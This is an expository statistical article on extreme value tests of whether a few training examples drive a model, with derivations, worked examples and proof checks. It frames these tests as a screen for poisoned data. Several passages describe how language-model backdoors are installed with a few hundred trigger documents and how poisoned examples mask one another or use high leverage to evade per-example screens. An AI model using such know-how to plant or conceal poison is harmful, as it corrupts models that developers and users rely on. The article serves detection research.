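# Extreme value tests of whether a few training examples drive a model, and their use in screening for poisoned data

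## Influence, poisoned data and the statistics of maxima

Some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model always affect it more than others. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century. Applied to training data, it estimates how large the greatest effect of any few examples should be when nothing is wrong. An observed effect far above that level is a reason to examine those examples, which may contain a recording error, a rare but genuine case, or data that an attacker planted.

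In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) developed an extreme value test of whether a few training examples drive the result of a linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in many dimensions. Nobody appears to have published such a test on neural networks trained on poisoned data, so any case for using it there has to rely on related work.

### Influence by removal and refitting

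Let D be a training set of N examples, and let φ(D) be one number of interest from a model fitted to D. It could be a regression coefficient, the error on a particular input, or the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The influence of a set S of examples is the change in that number when someone deletes S and fits the model again:

Δ(S) = φ(D) − φ(D without S)

For a single example, S has one member. Take the model y = θx, fit it by least squares to four points, and let the output of interest be the slope θ:

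- All of (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8): θ = 46/30 = 1.53
- Without (4, 8): θ = 14/14 = 1.00
- Influence of (4, 8): 1.53 − 1.00 = 0.53

For a given k, the most influential set consists of the k examples whose joint removal gives the largest Δ, and maximal influence is the influence of that set. Finding it is hard because 1,000 examples contain about 8 trillion different sets of five. Picking the k examples with the largest individual influence is unreliable because one example can hide the influence of another, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose that (4, 8) occurs twice in the data above. Deleting one copy moves the slope only from 1.70 to 1.53, because the other copy remains, but deleting both moves it to 1.00. The pair has an influence of 0.70, more than twice the sum of the copies' individual influences of 0.16 each.

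Every dataset, even a clean one, has a most influential set. Konrad and Kuschnig's null hypothesis is that the observed maximal influence reflects natural sampling variation. They call influence excessive when it is larger than that variation would plausibly produce.

### Poison and backdoors

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting examples or modifying existing ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's errors on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen. Backdoor poisoning links a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text, to a behaviour that the attacker wants, which the model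 then shows only when the trigger is present.

NIST points out that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor is much harder to notice, because standard evaluations rarely include the trigger, and it can take very little data to create. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data, each made up of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that the model reads), so a reviewer who read a random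 sample of the data would almost certainly miss them.

Searching for a few examples with outsized influence is attractive because a handful of documents that alone produce a behaviour should stand out when one measures what each part of the data contributes to it. Data sanitization, the removal of suspect examples before training, relies on the similar assumption that poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones. One early method that NIST describes, Region of Non-Interest, drops an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy, which makes it an influence test with accuracy as the output φ. It would do little against a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The defender has to choose an output that the poison changes, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

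Poisoned examples can also mask one another's influence. Souly and colleagues also poisoned models with 500 documents. Deleting any 250 would leave 250, which they found is enough to install the backdoor. Half of the poison could therefore have almost no influence on whether the attack works, even though the whole set is entirely responsible for it. A screen that scores examples one at a time, or in sets that are too small, could miss all of them.

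### Why the largest value needs its own yardstick

Suppose a defender searches 1,000 training examples for the most influential one, and a randomly chosen clean example would match its influence only once in 1,000 times. Even if all 1,000 examples were clean and independent, the chance that at least one would reach that level is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so finding one is unremarkable. In general, if a single value stays below x with probability F(x), the largest of N independent values stays below x with probability F(x)^N, and a maximum should be judged against this second distribution.

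In their slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) look at seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) that the economist Rachael Meager had analysed together. For each trial, they take the most influential single observation and compute p₀, the probability that an observation picked in advance would be at least as influential if the data were normally distributed. They also compute A, the largest number of comparisons for which the result would still be significant at the 5% level under the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The last column below, N × p₀, is the expected number of observations at least that influential in clean, normally distributed data of the same size.

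| Trial | N | p₀ | A | N × p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1,195 | 0.000260 | 192 | 0.31 |
| Mongolia | 961 | 0.001700 | 29 | 1.63 |
| Ethiopia | 3,113 | 0.000104 | 480 | 0.32 |
| Mexico | 16,560 | 0.000004 | 12,499 | 0.07 |
| Morocco | 5,498 | 0.000036 | 1,388 | 0.20 |
| Philippines | 1,113 | 0.002310 | 21 | 2.57 |
| India | 6,863 | 0.000046 | 1,086 | 0.32 |

None of these observations stays significant once every observation counts as a candidate, because A is smaller than N in all seven trials, though each looks highly significant when judged alone. In the Philippines, one would expect two or three observations that influential by chance. Mexico comes closest to significance, with a corrected p-value just above 5%, and a defender using a 10% threshold would flag it.

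The correction has two weaknesses. First, it takes p₀ from the normal distribution, and a probability of four in a million depends heavily on the exact shape of the far tail. If the real data have heavier tails, the true p₀ is larger and the evidence for excessive influence is even weaker. Second, the correction is hard to apply to sets of observations. The Mexican trial has 16,560 single observations but about 137 million pairs, and because those pairs overlap, dividing 0.05 by their number makes the threshold stricter than necessary. Extreme value theory avoids the counting by describing the distribution of the maximum directly.

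### The three limiting distributions

How fast the maximum of N values grows with N depends on the tail of their distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a heavy tail, the chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of x, like x^(−α), where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Normal and exponential distributions, whose tails are lighter than any power law, correspond to an infinite α.

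Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, define the typical size of the maximum as the level that N draws exceed about once on average. For a power law this level is N^(1/α), and for an exponential distribution it is the natural logarithm of N. The table applies this definition to five cases. Only the growth along each row is meaningful, because the units differ from row to row.

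| Distribution of a single value | Typical largest of 1,000 | Typical largest of 1,000,000 | Limit for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Weibull |
| Standard normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | Gumbel |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | Gumbel |
| Power law, α = 5 | 4.0 | 15.8 | Fréchet |
| Power law, α = 2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | Fréchet |

For the normal distribution, textbooks often give the approximation √(2 ln N), which yields 3.7 instead of 3.1 at N = 1,000. Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that such finite-size corrections are particularly large for this distribution. Formulas that hold for infinite N can be noticeably inaccurate at the sizes of real datasets.

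The last column of the table comes from a classical theorem of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. Rawat, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels*, state its conditions. The N values must be independent and must all have the same distribution. There must also be some way of shifting and rescaling the maximum, depending on N, so that its distribution settles down to a non-trivial limit as N grows. The theorem does not guarantee that such a limit exists. If one does, it belongs to one of three families, given here in standard form, as the probability that the rescaled maximum is at most y:

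- **Gumbel:** exp(−e^(−y)), for any y. It arises from unbounded distributions whose tails fall faster than every power law.
- **Fréchet:** exp(−y^(−α)), for y > 0. It arises from power-law tails with index α.
- **Weibull:** exp(−|y|^α), for y < 0, and 1 from there on. It arises when values cannot exceed some fixed upper end and thin out towards it like a power of the remaining distance.

The exponential distribution shows where such a formula comes from. A single value stays below w with probability 1 − e^(−w), so the largest of N independent values stays below w with probability (1 − e^(−w))^N. If we write w = ln N + y, where y is the distance from the typical maximum, this probability becomes (1 − e^(−y)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−y)) as N grows. The same steps with a power-law tail and w = N^(1/α) × y lead to the Fréchet formula.

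The result of a test can depend on the choice of family and of α. Under the Fréchet distribution with α = 5, the maximum has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.8 times its typical size. With α = 2, that threshold rises to 4.4 times. At the 5% level, a maximum three times the typical size would therefore count as excessive in a dataset with α = 5 but not in one with α = 2. Konrad and Kuschnig find that maximal influence in linear regression follows either a Gumbel or a Fréchet distribution, depending on the tails of the data and the size of the set. They rule out the Weibull because the influence on a regression coefficient has no upper bound. That reasoning does not apply to an output such as a probability, which cannot change by more than 1.

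The notation in this literature is easy to misread because papers use ξ for different quantities. Many statisticians combine the three families into one formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, with a "shape" parameter that is positive for Fréchet, zero for Gumbel and negative for Weibull. For a power-law tail x^(−α), which belongs to the Fréchet case, the shape is 1/α, as *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) explains. Rawat and colleagues write the shape as ξ and call it the tail index, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Konrad and Kuschnig use ξ for α itself, so a larger ξ means a lighter tail. Data with α = 5 have ξ = 0.2 in Rawat and colleagues' notation and ξ = 5 in Konrad and Kuschnig's. From here on, α always stands for the tail index, and the shape is 1/α.

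Influence values do not exactly meet the theorem's conditions, because all N come from the same fitted model and two sets that share a member have related influence. Some dependence is harmless. If only neighbouring values in a sequence are related, one can cut the sequence into blocks longer than the range of that dependence and take the largest value in each block. Pruszczyk and Schehr note that these block maxima are nearly independent, so the classical result applies to them. The result fails under strong dependence, such as that between successive positions of a random walk. Training data have no natural order that puts related examples side by side, so whether their dependence is harmless has to be established case by case.

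### Three sources of variation

A large measured influence can arise by chance in different ways, and evidence about one of them does not settle the others.

Another draw of N clean examples from the same population would have a different most influential set, with a larger or smaller influence. Konrad and Kuschnig's null distribution covers only this sampling variation. That is reasonable in ordinary linear regression, where a given dataset has a single best fit and a formula gives the exact influence of any set without refitting.

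Neural networks start from random weights and process their data in random order, so training twice on the same dataset can give different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and changed only the order of two images of the same digit. Standard methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Panda and colleagues therefore recast influence as a test of whether models trained with and without an example differ by more than the variation between runs. An example can pass that test and still be no more influential than the top example in any clean dataset, so passing is evidence that an influence is real, but not that it is excessive.

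Averaging over many runs reduces this noise but takes more compute. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of a small language model to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples individually from a set of 1,024 text sequences, with the whole comparison repeated for 50 random seeds.

**Error in the influence estimate.** Because retraining takes so much compute, most work on large models relies on influence estimates, which approximate the effect of removing examples without retraining. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps of the standard method, the influence function. The method extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal, then treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters. The estimate for a group is therefore the sum of the estimates for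 its members, which is not true of the real effect.

In the four-point example above, the influence function gives (4, 8) an influence of 0.25, but the true value is 0.53. When that point occurs twice, the estimate for the pair is 0.21 and the true value is 0.70. Konrad and Kuschnig note that influence functions systematically underestimate the influence of sets and of highly influential points, as they do here. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the examples that a test of the maximum depends on.

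Random noise in the estimates has the opposite effect, because a search for the largest value tends to pick examples whose errors are large and positive. If 1,000 examples had no influence and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the largest estimate would still typically be about three standard deviations above zero.

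## The theory: how large maximal influence should be in linear regression

Of the three sources of variation, only sampling variation remains in least-squares regression. To derive its effect, Konrad and Kuschnig first find the influence of any given set, then the distribution of the largest influence among all sets of that size.

### The exact influence of a set

Take the model y = θx with a single feature x. Let θ̂ be the slope fitted to all N examples, θ̂₋S the slope fitted after deleting the set S, and r = y − θ̂x the residual of an example in the full fit. The sum Σ_S runs over the deleted examples, and Σ_rest runs over the others.

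1. The slope that minimizes the squared errors satisfies θ̂ Σx² = Σxy, where both sums run over all N examples.
2. Splitting both sums gives θ̂ Σ_rest x² + θ̂ Σ_S x² = Σ_rest xy + Σ_S xy.
3. Moving the second term to the right gives θ̂ Σ_rest x² = Σ_rest xy + Σ_S x(y − θ̂x). The bracket is the residual, so the last sum is Σ_S xr.
4. The slope without S satisfies its own version of step 1, θ̂₋S Σ_rest x² = Σ_rest xy.
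5. Subtracting step 4 from step 3 and dividing by Σ_rest x² gives the influence:

Δ(S) = θ̂ − θ̂₋S = Σ_S xr / Σ_rest x²

This is the one-feature case of Proposition 1 in Konrad and Kuschnig. With several features, the same steps in matrix form give Δ(S) = (X′X + λI)⁻¹ X_S′r_S, where X′X is computed from only the remaining examples. The optional λ is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

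In the earlier four-point example, the point (4, 8) has a residual of 1.87, so the product of its feature and residual is 7.47. The squared features of the other three points are 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 14, so the true influence of (4, 8) is 7.47/14 = 0.53. The influence function divides 7.47 by 30, the sum over all four points, which gives 0.25. Only the denominator is wrong. For a single example, the exact influence is the influence function's estimate divided by 1 − h, where the leverage h is the example's share of the total squared feature (here 16/30).

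The products in the numerator add up, but the denominator shrinks with every deletion, so the members of a set affect one another's influence. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) shows that adding an example to a set with numerator W and denominator G raises the set's influence by (wG + cW) / (G(G − c)), where w is the new example's product xr and c is its squared feature. An example on the fitted line has w = 0 and no influence alone. If W is positive, deleting it with the set still increases the influence, because this removes some of the feature variation.

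The formula breaks down if the feature does not vary among the remaining examples. Konrad and Kuschnig assume this does not happen, but a backdoor trigger could cause it. Suppose a feature equals 1 in five planted examples, all labelled 1, and 0 everywhere else. Without those five, least squares cannot determine the coefficient. Adding a ridge penalty of λ = 1 fixes this and gives a coefficient of 5/6, or 0.83, on the full data. Deleting one planted example lowers it by only 0.03, but deleting all five lowers it to zero. The limit theorems below do not apply to such a feature, because they require its variation to be spread over the whole dataset.

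### What a large dataset simplifies

If the squared feature has a finite mean E[X²], the denominator grows in proportion to N, and deleting a handful of examples barely changes it. For large N and a small set,

N × Δ(S) ≈ Σ_S xr / E[X²]

In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this approximation holds for all sets of a fixed size k at once, provided that the denominator stabilizes quickly enough and the fitted products come close to the true ones. The model can include other covariates, in which case x is the part of the feature that those covariates do not predict. Konrad and Kuschnig keep this adjustment for covariates fixed when they delete S, so refitting the entire model could give a slightly different answer.

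The approximation turns a search over sets into a ranking of single examples. Maximal influence is roughly the sum of the k largest products xr, divided by N × E[X²]. Konrad and Kuschnig warn in their slides that standard extreme value theory requires independent observations and that sets create dependence, but the approximation eases this concern. The Mexican microcredit trial has about 137 million overlapping pairs, yet the most influential pair depends only on the two largest of 16,560 products, and the products are nearly independent if the observations are.

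It is easier to get the value of the maximal influence right than to identify the set of examples that produces it. Konrad and Kuschnig note that when two sets have almost equal sums, a small error can swap one for the other and leave the maximal influence nearly unchanged. A defender could then have a sound p-value and still inspect the wrong examples.

### Sets of fixed size

Let X be the feature of a random example and R its residual from the true regression line. Theorem 1 of Konrad and Kuschnig covers sets whose size k stays fixed as N grows. Its assumptions, including those that appear only in the proof or the discussion, are:

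- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- E[X²] is finite.
- At least one of X and R has a power-law tail. Their tail indices are α_x and α_r, one of which may be infinite.
- X and R are independent of each other. Konrad and Kuschnig mention this only when they discuss the limitations of their work.

Under these conditions, they conclude, maximal influence follows a Fréchet distribution whose α is the smaller of α_x and α_r, the index of the heavier tail. As in the classical theorem, this limit describes the maximum after shifting and rescaling. Before rescaling, the influence of the top example changes with N like N^(1/α) / N, so for α = 5 it shrinks like N^(−0.8).

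The proof starts with the tail of a single product XR. Suppose X has the heavier tail, with P(X > t) ≈ ct^(−α) for large t. If R takes a positive value r, the product exceeds t when X exceeds t/r, which has probability about c(r/t)^α. Averaging over r gives c × E[R^α] × t^(−α), plus a similar term if both factors can be negative. The lighter-tailed factor therefore changes the constant but not the exponent α, and an extreme product usually comes from one very large factor and one ordinary one. The most influential example tends to have high leverage and an ordinary residual if the features have the heavier tail, or an ordinary feature and a very unusual label if the residuals do.

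When both tails have the same index, the product's tail gains a logarithmic factor. For two pure power laws, the tail is t^(−α) × (1 + α ln t), which has the same index but approaches its limiting form slowly. Konrad and Kuschnig's conclusion for this case is correct, but the textbook result they cite is about sums of heavy-tailed variables, not products.

The numerator C is the sum of the products in S. Konrad and Kuschnig reason that its upper tail behaves like that of its largest term, so C also has index α. The denominator D is the sum of squared features over the remaining examples. Their Lemma 1 shows that 1/D is approximately normal, with a mean of 1/(N × E[X²]) and a standard deviation that falls like N^(−3/2). They then treat C and 1/D as independent in the limit. Lemma 2 finishes the proof with the same averaging argument as above, which shows that the product of a heavy-tailed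 variable and an independent light-tailed one keeps the heavy tail's index.

Corollary 1 gives a Gumbel distribution as the limit when both indices are infinite. This result needs one more condition than Konrad and Kuschnig give. If features and residuals are both bounded, as they are when every feature is a yes-or-no answer and every label lies between 0 and 1, their product is bounded too, and its maximum may follow the Weibull distribution, which Konrad and Kuschnig rule out. For example, if the two factors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the limit is Weibull with α = 2. A Gumbel distribution fitted to such data would allow for impossible values, so the test would tend to miss excessive influence rather than raise false alarms.

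### A product of 8 among 1,000 examples

Suppose a defender fits a line to N = 1,000 examples and finds that the largest product of feature x and residual r is 8. The features and residuals are independent and standard normal. Konrad and Kuschnig observe in their slides that the influence of one such example is distributed like the difference of two chi-square variables, divided by twice a third chi-square variable. The numerator comes from the identity xr = ((x + r)² − (x − r)²)/4. For large N, the defender can consider just the product w = xr, which has density K₀(|w|)/π, where K₀(|w|) is a Bessel function that falls slightly faster than e^(−|w|).

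Integrating this density from 8 upwards gives a probability of 0.000044 that a single clean example reaches 8. The probability that at least one of 1,000 clean examples does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000044)^1000, or 0.043, which is only just significant at the 5% level. This assumes that the defender decided in advance to look for examples that raise the slope. If a product of −8 would have caused equal concern, the p-value is 0.085.

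The second row of the table repeats the calculation with heavier-tailed residuals, which follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom (α = 5), rescaled to keep their variance at 1. The features remain normal. The typical largest product is the level that, on average, one in 1,000 clean examples exceeds. None of these figures comes from Konrad and Kuschnig.

| Residuals | Typical largest product | Product needed for p = 0.05 | p-value of 8, single example | p-value of 8, as the maximum |
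|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.1 | 7.9 | 0.000044 | 0.043 |
| Student's t, α = 5 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 0.00032 | 0.27 |

With the heavier tail, more than a quarter of clean datasets would contain a product of 8 or more. The two kinds of residual have the same mean and variance and would look very similar in a histogram. A defender who wrongly assumed normal residuals would flag a harmless example.

The normal case also shows how rough the limiting formula can be at this sample size. Because the product's tail falls almost like e^(−w), the limit is a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1. When centred on the typical maximum of 5.1, this distribution gives a product of 8 a p-value of 0.052. The exact p-value is 0.043, so only the exact calculation makes the product significant at the 5% level. Fitting the scale to the data, as Konrad and Kuschnig do, should reduce this error.

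Significance is also a poor guide to how much an example changes the slope. An example with a product of 8 is unusual for clean data, but removing it moves the slope by only about 8/1,000 = 0.008, a quarter of the slope's standard error of 0.032.

### Checking the proof of Theorem 1

The checks from here on are not in the work of Konrad and Kuschnig, although several rest on older results in statistics.

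Theorem 1 assumes that X² has a finite mean, while Lemma 1 also requires a finite mean for X⁴. Features with α_x between 2 and 4 meet the first condition but not the second. The weaker condition is enough because, by the law of large numbers, D/N converges to E[X²], and even the largest single squared feature becomes negligible compared with N. In the limit, dividing C by D/N therefore changes the scale of its distribution but not its shape. Lemma 1 describes the fluctuations of D/N around E[X²], which vanish in the limit. For example, with 1,000 standard normal features, D has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45.

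The Gumbel case requires more care because the largest light-tailed product varies by a roughly fixed amount around a level that keeps rising with N. The relative error in D therefore has to shrink faster than that level grows, which it does because light-tailed features have finite moments of every order.

Convergence can still be slow when α_x is barely above 2. The largest squared feature's share of D falls like N^(2/α_x − 1), so when α_x = 2.5, a thousandfold increase in N reduces it only by a factor of four. When α_x is below 2, the theorem no longer applies. *Convergence to a Stable Distribution Via Order Statistics* (LePage, Woodroofe and Zinn, 1981) explains that the largest few terms determine the limit of such heavy-tailed sums. D therefore never settles, and a single example can keep a large share of the leverage however large N is.

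The same argument repairs the claim that C and 1/D are independent in the limit, because D/N tends to a constant and a constant is independent of everything. The proof therefore doesn't need the existing theorems on the limiting independence of the maximum and the sum of the same variables. Those theorems don't apply directly here, since C contains the products XR and D contains the squares X². *A Higher Order Expansion for the Joint Density of the Sum and the Maximum* (Grady and Smith, 2003) summarizes them for Gumbel-type tails, and *The limit theorems on extreme order statistics and partial sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) also covers power laws with α above 2.

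The assumption that X and R are independent is harder to drop. In many datasets, the residuals spread out as the feature grows. For example, incomes vary more among people with more education. Suppose the residual is X times an independent light-tailed error. Then XR contains X², and its tail index is α_x/2 instead of α_x. For α_x = 5, the true index of the influence is 2.5, and the typical largest product grows like N^0.4 instead of N^0.2. The 5% threshold also rises from 1.8 to 3.3 times the typical maximum. A defender who estimated the tail of the feature and relied on Theorem 1 would set the threshold far too low and flag many clean datasets.

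### Sets of two or more examples

For k = 1, the Fréchet limit follows from the classical theorem, because maximal influence is the largest of N independent products divided by something close to a constant. For larger k, Konrad and Kuschnig show that the numerator lies in the Fréchet "domain of attraction", meaning that the largest of many such numerators would approach a Fréchet distribution. This result determines how fast the tail of the numerator's distribution falls, but not the rest of the distribution.

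The correct limit is known. For power-law tails, the k largest of N independent values, divided by N^(1/α), converge together to the k largest points of a Poisson process, a standard model of randomly scattered points, as *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) shows. One can generate these points by adding up independent exponential waiting times. If Γ₁ is the first waiting time, Γ₂ the sum of the first two and so on, the points are Γ₁^(−1/α), Γ₂^(−1/α) and so on, up to a constant factor. Maximal influence for sets of size k therefore behaves like

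Γ₁^(−1/α) + Γ₂^(−1/α) + … + Γ_k^(−1/α)

The first term alone has a Fréchet distribution, but the sum of two or more terms does not, although its tail still decays like x^(−α). According to *Hidden regular variation for point processes and the single/multiple large point heuristic* (2021), the second-largest value has a tail index of 2α, the third-largest 3α and so on, so an extreme sum almost always comes from one very large term. Theorem 1 therefore gives the right tail index for every fixed k, but the right distribution only for k = 1. Corollary 1 has the same problem, because the sum of the two largest light-tailed products does not have a Gumbel distribution.

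The practical error is small for pairs (k = 2) when a defender approximates the true limit by a Gumbel or Fréchet distribution with the same mean and variance, and with the correct α in the Fréchet case. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% then has a true rate of 4.7% for light tails that fall like e^(−w), and 5.3% for a power law with α = 5. At a nominal 0.1%, the true rates are 0.035% and 0.055%, so the test is stricter than it appears.

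### Sets that grow with the data

Theorem 2 of Konrad and Kuschnig covers sets whose size grows without limit but more slowly than N, such as the √N most influential examples. It assumes that the products XR satisfy the conditions of a central limit theorem, which for independent draws essentially means a finite variance. The limiting distribution of maximal influence is then Gumbel, even if X or R has a power-law tail.

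Their proof treats the numerator as a sum of k terms, which the central limit theorem makes approximately normal when k is large. Normal distributions belong to the Gumbel domain of attraction, and multiplying by the well-behaved 1/D does not change that. Both steps are open to objection. The central limit theorem describes k examples picked in advance or at random, but the examples in the most influential set are picked because their products are the largest. And belonging to the Gumbel domain of attraction means that the largest of many normal draws is approximately Gumbel, but the numerator is a single draw, so if it has a normal limit, maximal influence does too.

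Existing theory on sums of extreme values gives a normal limit in most of the cases that Theorem 2 covers. Lo (1989), in *A note on the asymptotic normality of sums of extreme values*, proved that the sum of the k largest values, suitably centred and rescaled, has a normal limit for every distribution in the Gumbel domain, as long as k grows and k/N goes to zero. Csörgő and Mason (1986), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Sums of Extreme Values from a Regularly Varying Distribution*, had already described the limits for power laws with any α. As Lo restates their result, the limit is normal when α is at least 2.

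This is because no single term dominates the sum as k grows. Given the (k + 1)-th largest product, the k larger products behave like independent draws from the tail above it, so an ordinary central limit theorem applies to their sum. This cut-off also varies from sample to sample, which adds to the variance. For tails that fall like e^(−w), the draws and the cut-off each contribute about k, so the sum has a variance of about 2k.

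Using a Gumbel distribution when the true distribution is normal makes the test too cautious. The table shows the actual false alarm rate when a defender uses a Gumbel distribution with the right mean and variance. As k grows, this rate moves from the middle column towards the last one.

| Nominal false alarm rate | True rate for pairs, light tails | True rate in the normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
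| 1% | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.035% | 0.00004% |

Testing against the Gumbel distribution instead of the normal gives fewer false alarms but less power. To reach p = 0.01, the influence of a large set has to be 3.1 standard deviations above the clean average under the Gumbel, compared with 2.3 under the normal.

With heavy tails the error can go the other way, because the normal limit gives little information about very rare values in a finite dataset. For example, 1,000 products drawn from a pure power law with α = 3 have finite variance, so Theorem 2 applies. For a set of 30, a Gumbel distribution with the right mean and variance puts the 0.01% threshold at about 263. But one enormous product is enough to push the sum past that threshold, and the true probability of exceeding it is about 0.06%. Very small p-values for large sets therefore deserve suspicion whenever the tails follow a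 power law.

Konrad and Kuschnig's slides instead state Theorem 2 for k equal to a fixed proportion of N, which the other version excludes because it requires k/N to go to zero. Csörgő, Haeusler and Mason (1991), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Extreme Sums*, cover both cases. They identify every possible limit for the sum of the k largest values when k/N tends to zero or to a fraction below one, and give the exact condition for a normal limit. If the distribution is smooth and has finite variance, the limit for a fixed proportion is normal too.

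Deleting a fixed proportion of the data also changes the size of the effect. In the example with normal features and residuals, deleting the most influential 1% moves the slope by about 0.04 whether N is a thousand or a million, while the slope's standard error falls from 0.032 to 0.001. In a large enough clean dataset, deleting the most influential 1% will always shift the estimate by many standard errors, so overturning a result by removing 1% of the data is not a sign of tampering.

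Testing sets can nevertheless reveal what a test of single examples misses. Suppose an attacker adds ten examples to the normal dataset of about 1,000, and each has a product of 5 after fitting. Together they move the slope by 0.05, or about 1.6 standard errors. None of them stands out, because the largest product in clean data is typically 5.1 and a maximum of 5 has a p-value of 0.66. The ten largest products in clean data sum to about 38, with a standard deviation of 4. With the planted examples, the top ten sum to at least 50, which is about three standard deviations higher and would occur in fewer than 1% of clean datasets. A defender who tested sets of ten would flag this set, but would need a reason to choose that size.

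## How the test is run, and what simulations show

The limit theorems say which family the null distribution belongs to, but not its location or scale. A defender usually has one dataset, and therefore one observed maximum, from which to estimate them. Konrad and Kuschnig get more maxima by cutting the data into blocks. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Choose an output, a direction of change and a set size k, and find the most influential set.
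2. Estimate the tail indices of the features and residuals, and use them to choose a Gumbel or a Fréchet distribution.
3. Set the most influential set aside, divide the remaining examples into M blocks, and find the maximal influence within each block.
4. Fit the location and scale to these M block maxima by maximum likelihood, and correct for the size of the blocks.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that the corrected distribution exceeds the observed maximal influence.

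### Searching for the set

Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that checking every set of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. The obvious shortcut is to score each example once and take the k examples with the highest scores.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this shortcut can fail even in linear regression. If the scores are influence-function estimates, which leave out the factor 1/(1 − h), the shortcut can pick the wrong example when k = 1. Correcting each score for leverage solves the problem for single examples but not for sets.

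The five examples below show why. They come from a regression through the origin, with squared features that sum to 27.

| Example | Feature x | Residual r | Product w = xr | Squared feature c | Influence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6/26 = 0.23 |
| B | 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 9 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| C | 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 9 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| D | 2 | −3.5 | −7 | 4 | −7/23 = −0.30 |
| E | 2 | −3.5 | −7 | 4 | −7/23 = −0.30 |

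A ranking picks A and either B or C, a pair with an influence of 10/17 = 0.59, but the most influential pair is B and C, at 8/9 = 0.89. B and C are identical, so each masks the other's influence until both are deleted. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. By their formula, deleting all c copies of an example with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the influence of deleting one. Here h is 9/27, so the pair has four times the influence of a single copy. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, which makes repeated, high-leverage poison especially easy to miss in a ranking.

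The opposite failure is cancellation, where deleting a second example undoes part of the effect of deleting the first. When the output is a single slope, this cannot happen between two examples with positive products, because the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, but it can happen when the output is a prediction from a line with an intercept. For a line fitted to the points (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, −2), deleting (3, −2) raises the prediction at x = 1.5 by 0.33, and deleting (0, 1) raises it by 0.08. These are the two largest increases from single deletions, but deleting both points raises the prediction by only 0.25, less than deleting (3, −2) alone.

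Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, proposed a better heuristic, adaptive greedy search. It deletes the most influential example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats until it has deleted k examples. In the four-point case, it deletes (3, −2) and then (1, 0), which raises the prediction by 0.50. That avoids the cancellation, but the best pair is (0, 1) and (1, 0), which raises the prediction by 1.25. The search can't find this pair because it never reverses its first deletion. *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that, in the setting where cancellation makes the simple ranking fail, adaptive search finds the best pair if the most influential single example belongs to it. The four-point case doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the five-example table, where adaptive search starts with A and ends at 0.59.

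For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig have since made the search exact. Their algorithm uses a method for maximizing ratios that Dinkelbach published in 1967. Let W and G again be the numerator and denominator of a set's influence, and T the sum of all squared features. The set has an influence above some value η exactly when W − ηG is positive. Because G is T minus the squared features in the set, this expression equals the sum of w + ηc over the set, minus the constant ηT. For a given η, the best set therefore consists of the k examples with the highest values of w + ηc. The algorithm starts from η = 0, takes the top k, uses their influence as the next η, and stops when the set no longer changes. For pairs from the table above:

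| Round | η | Score of A | Score of B and of C | Pair chosen | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | A, B | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 6.59 | 9.29 | B, C | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 6.89 | 12 | B, C | 0.89 |

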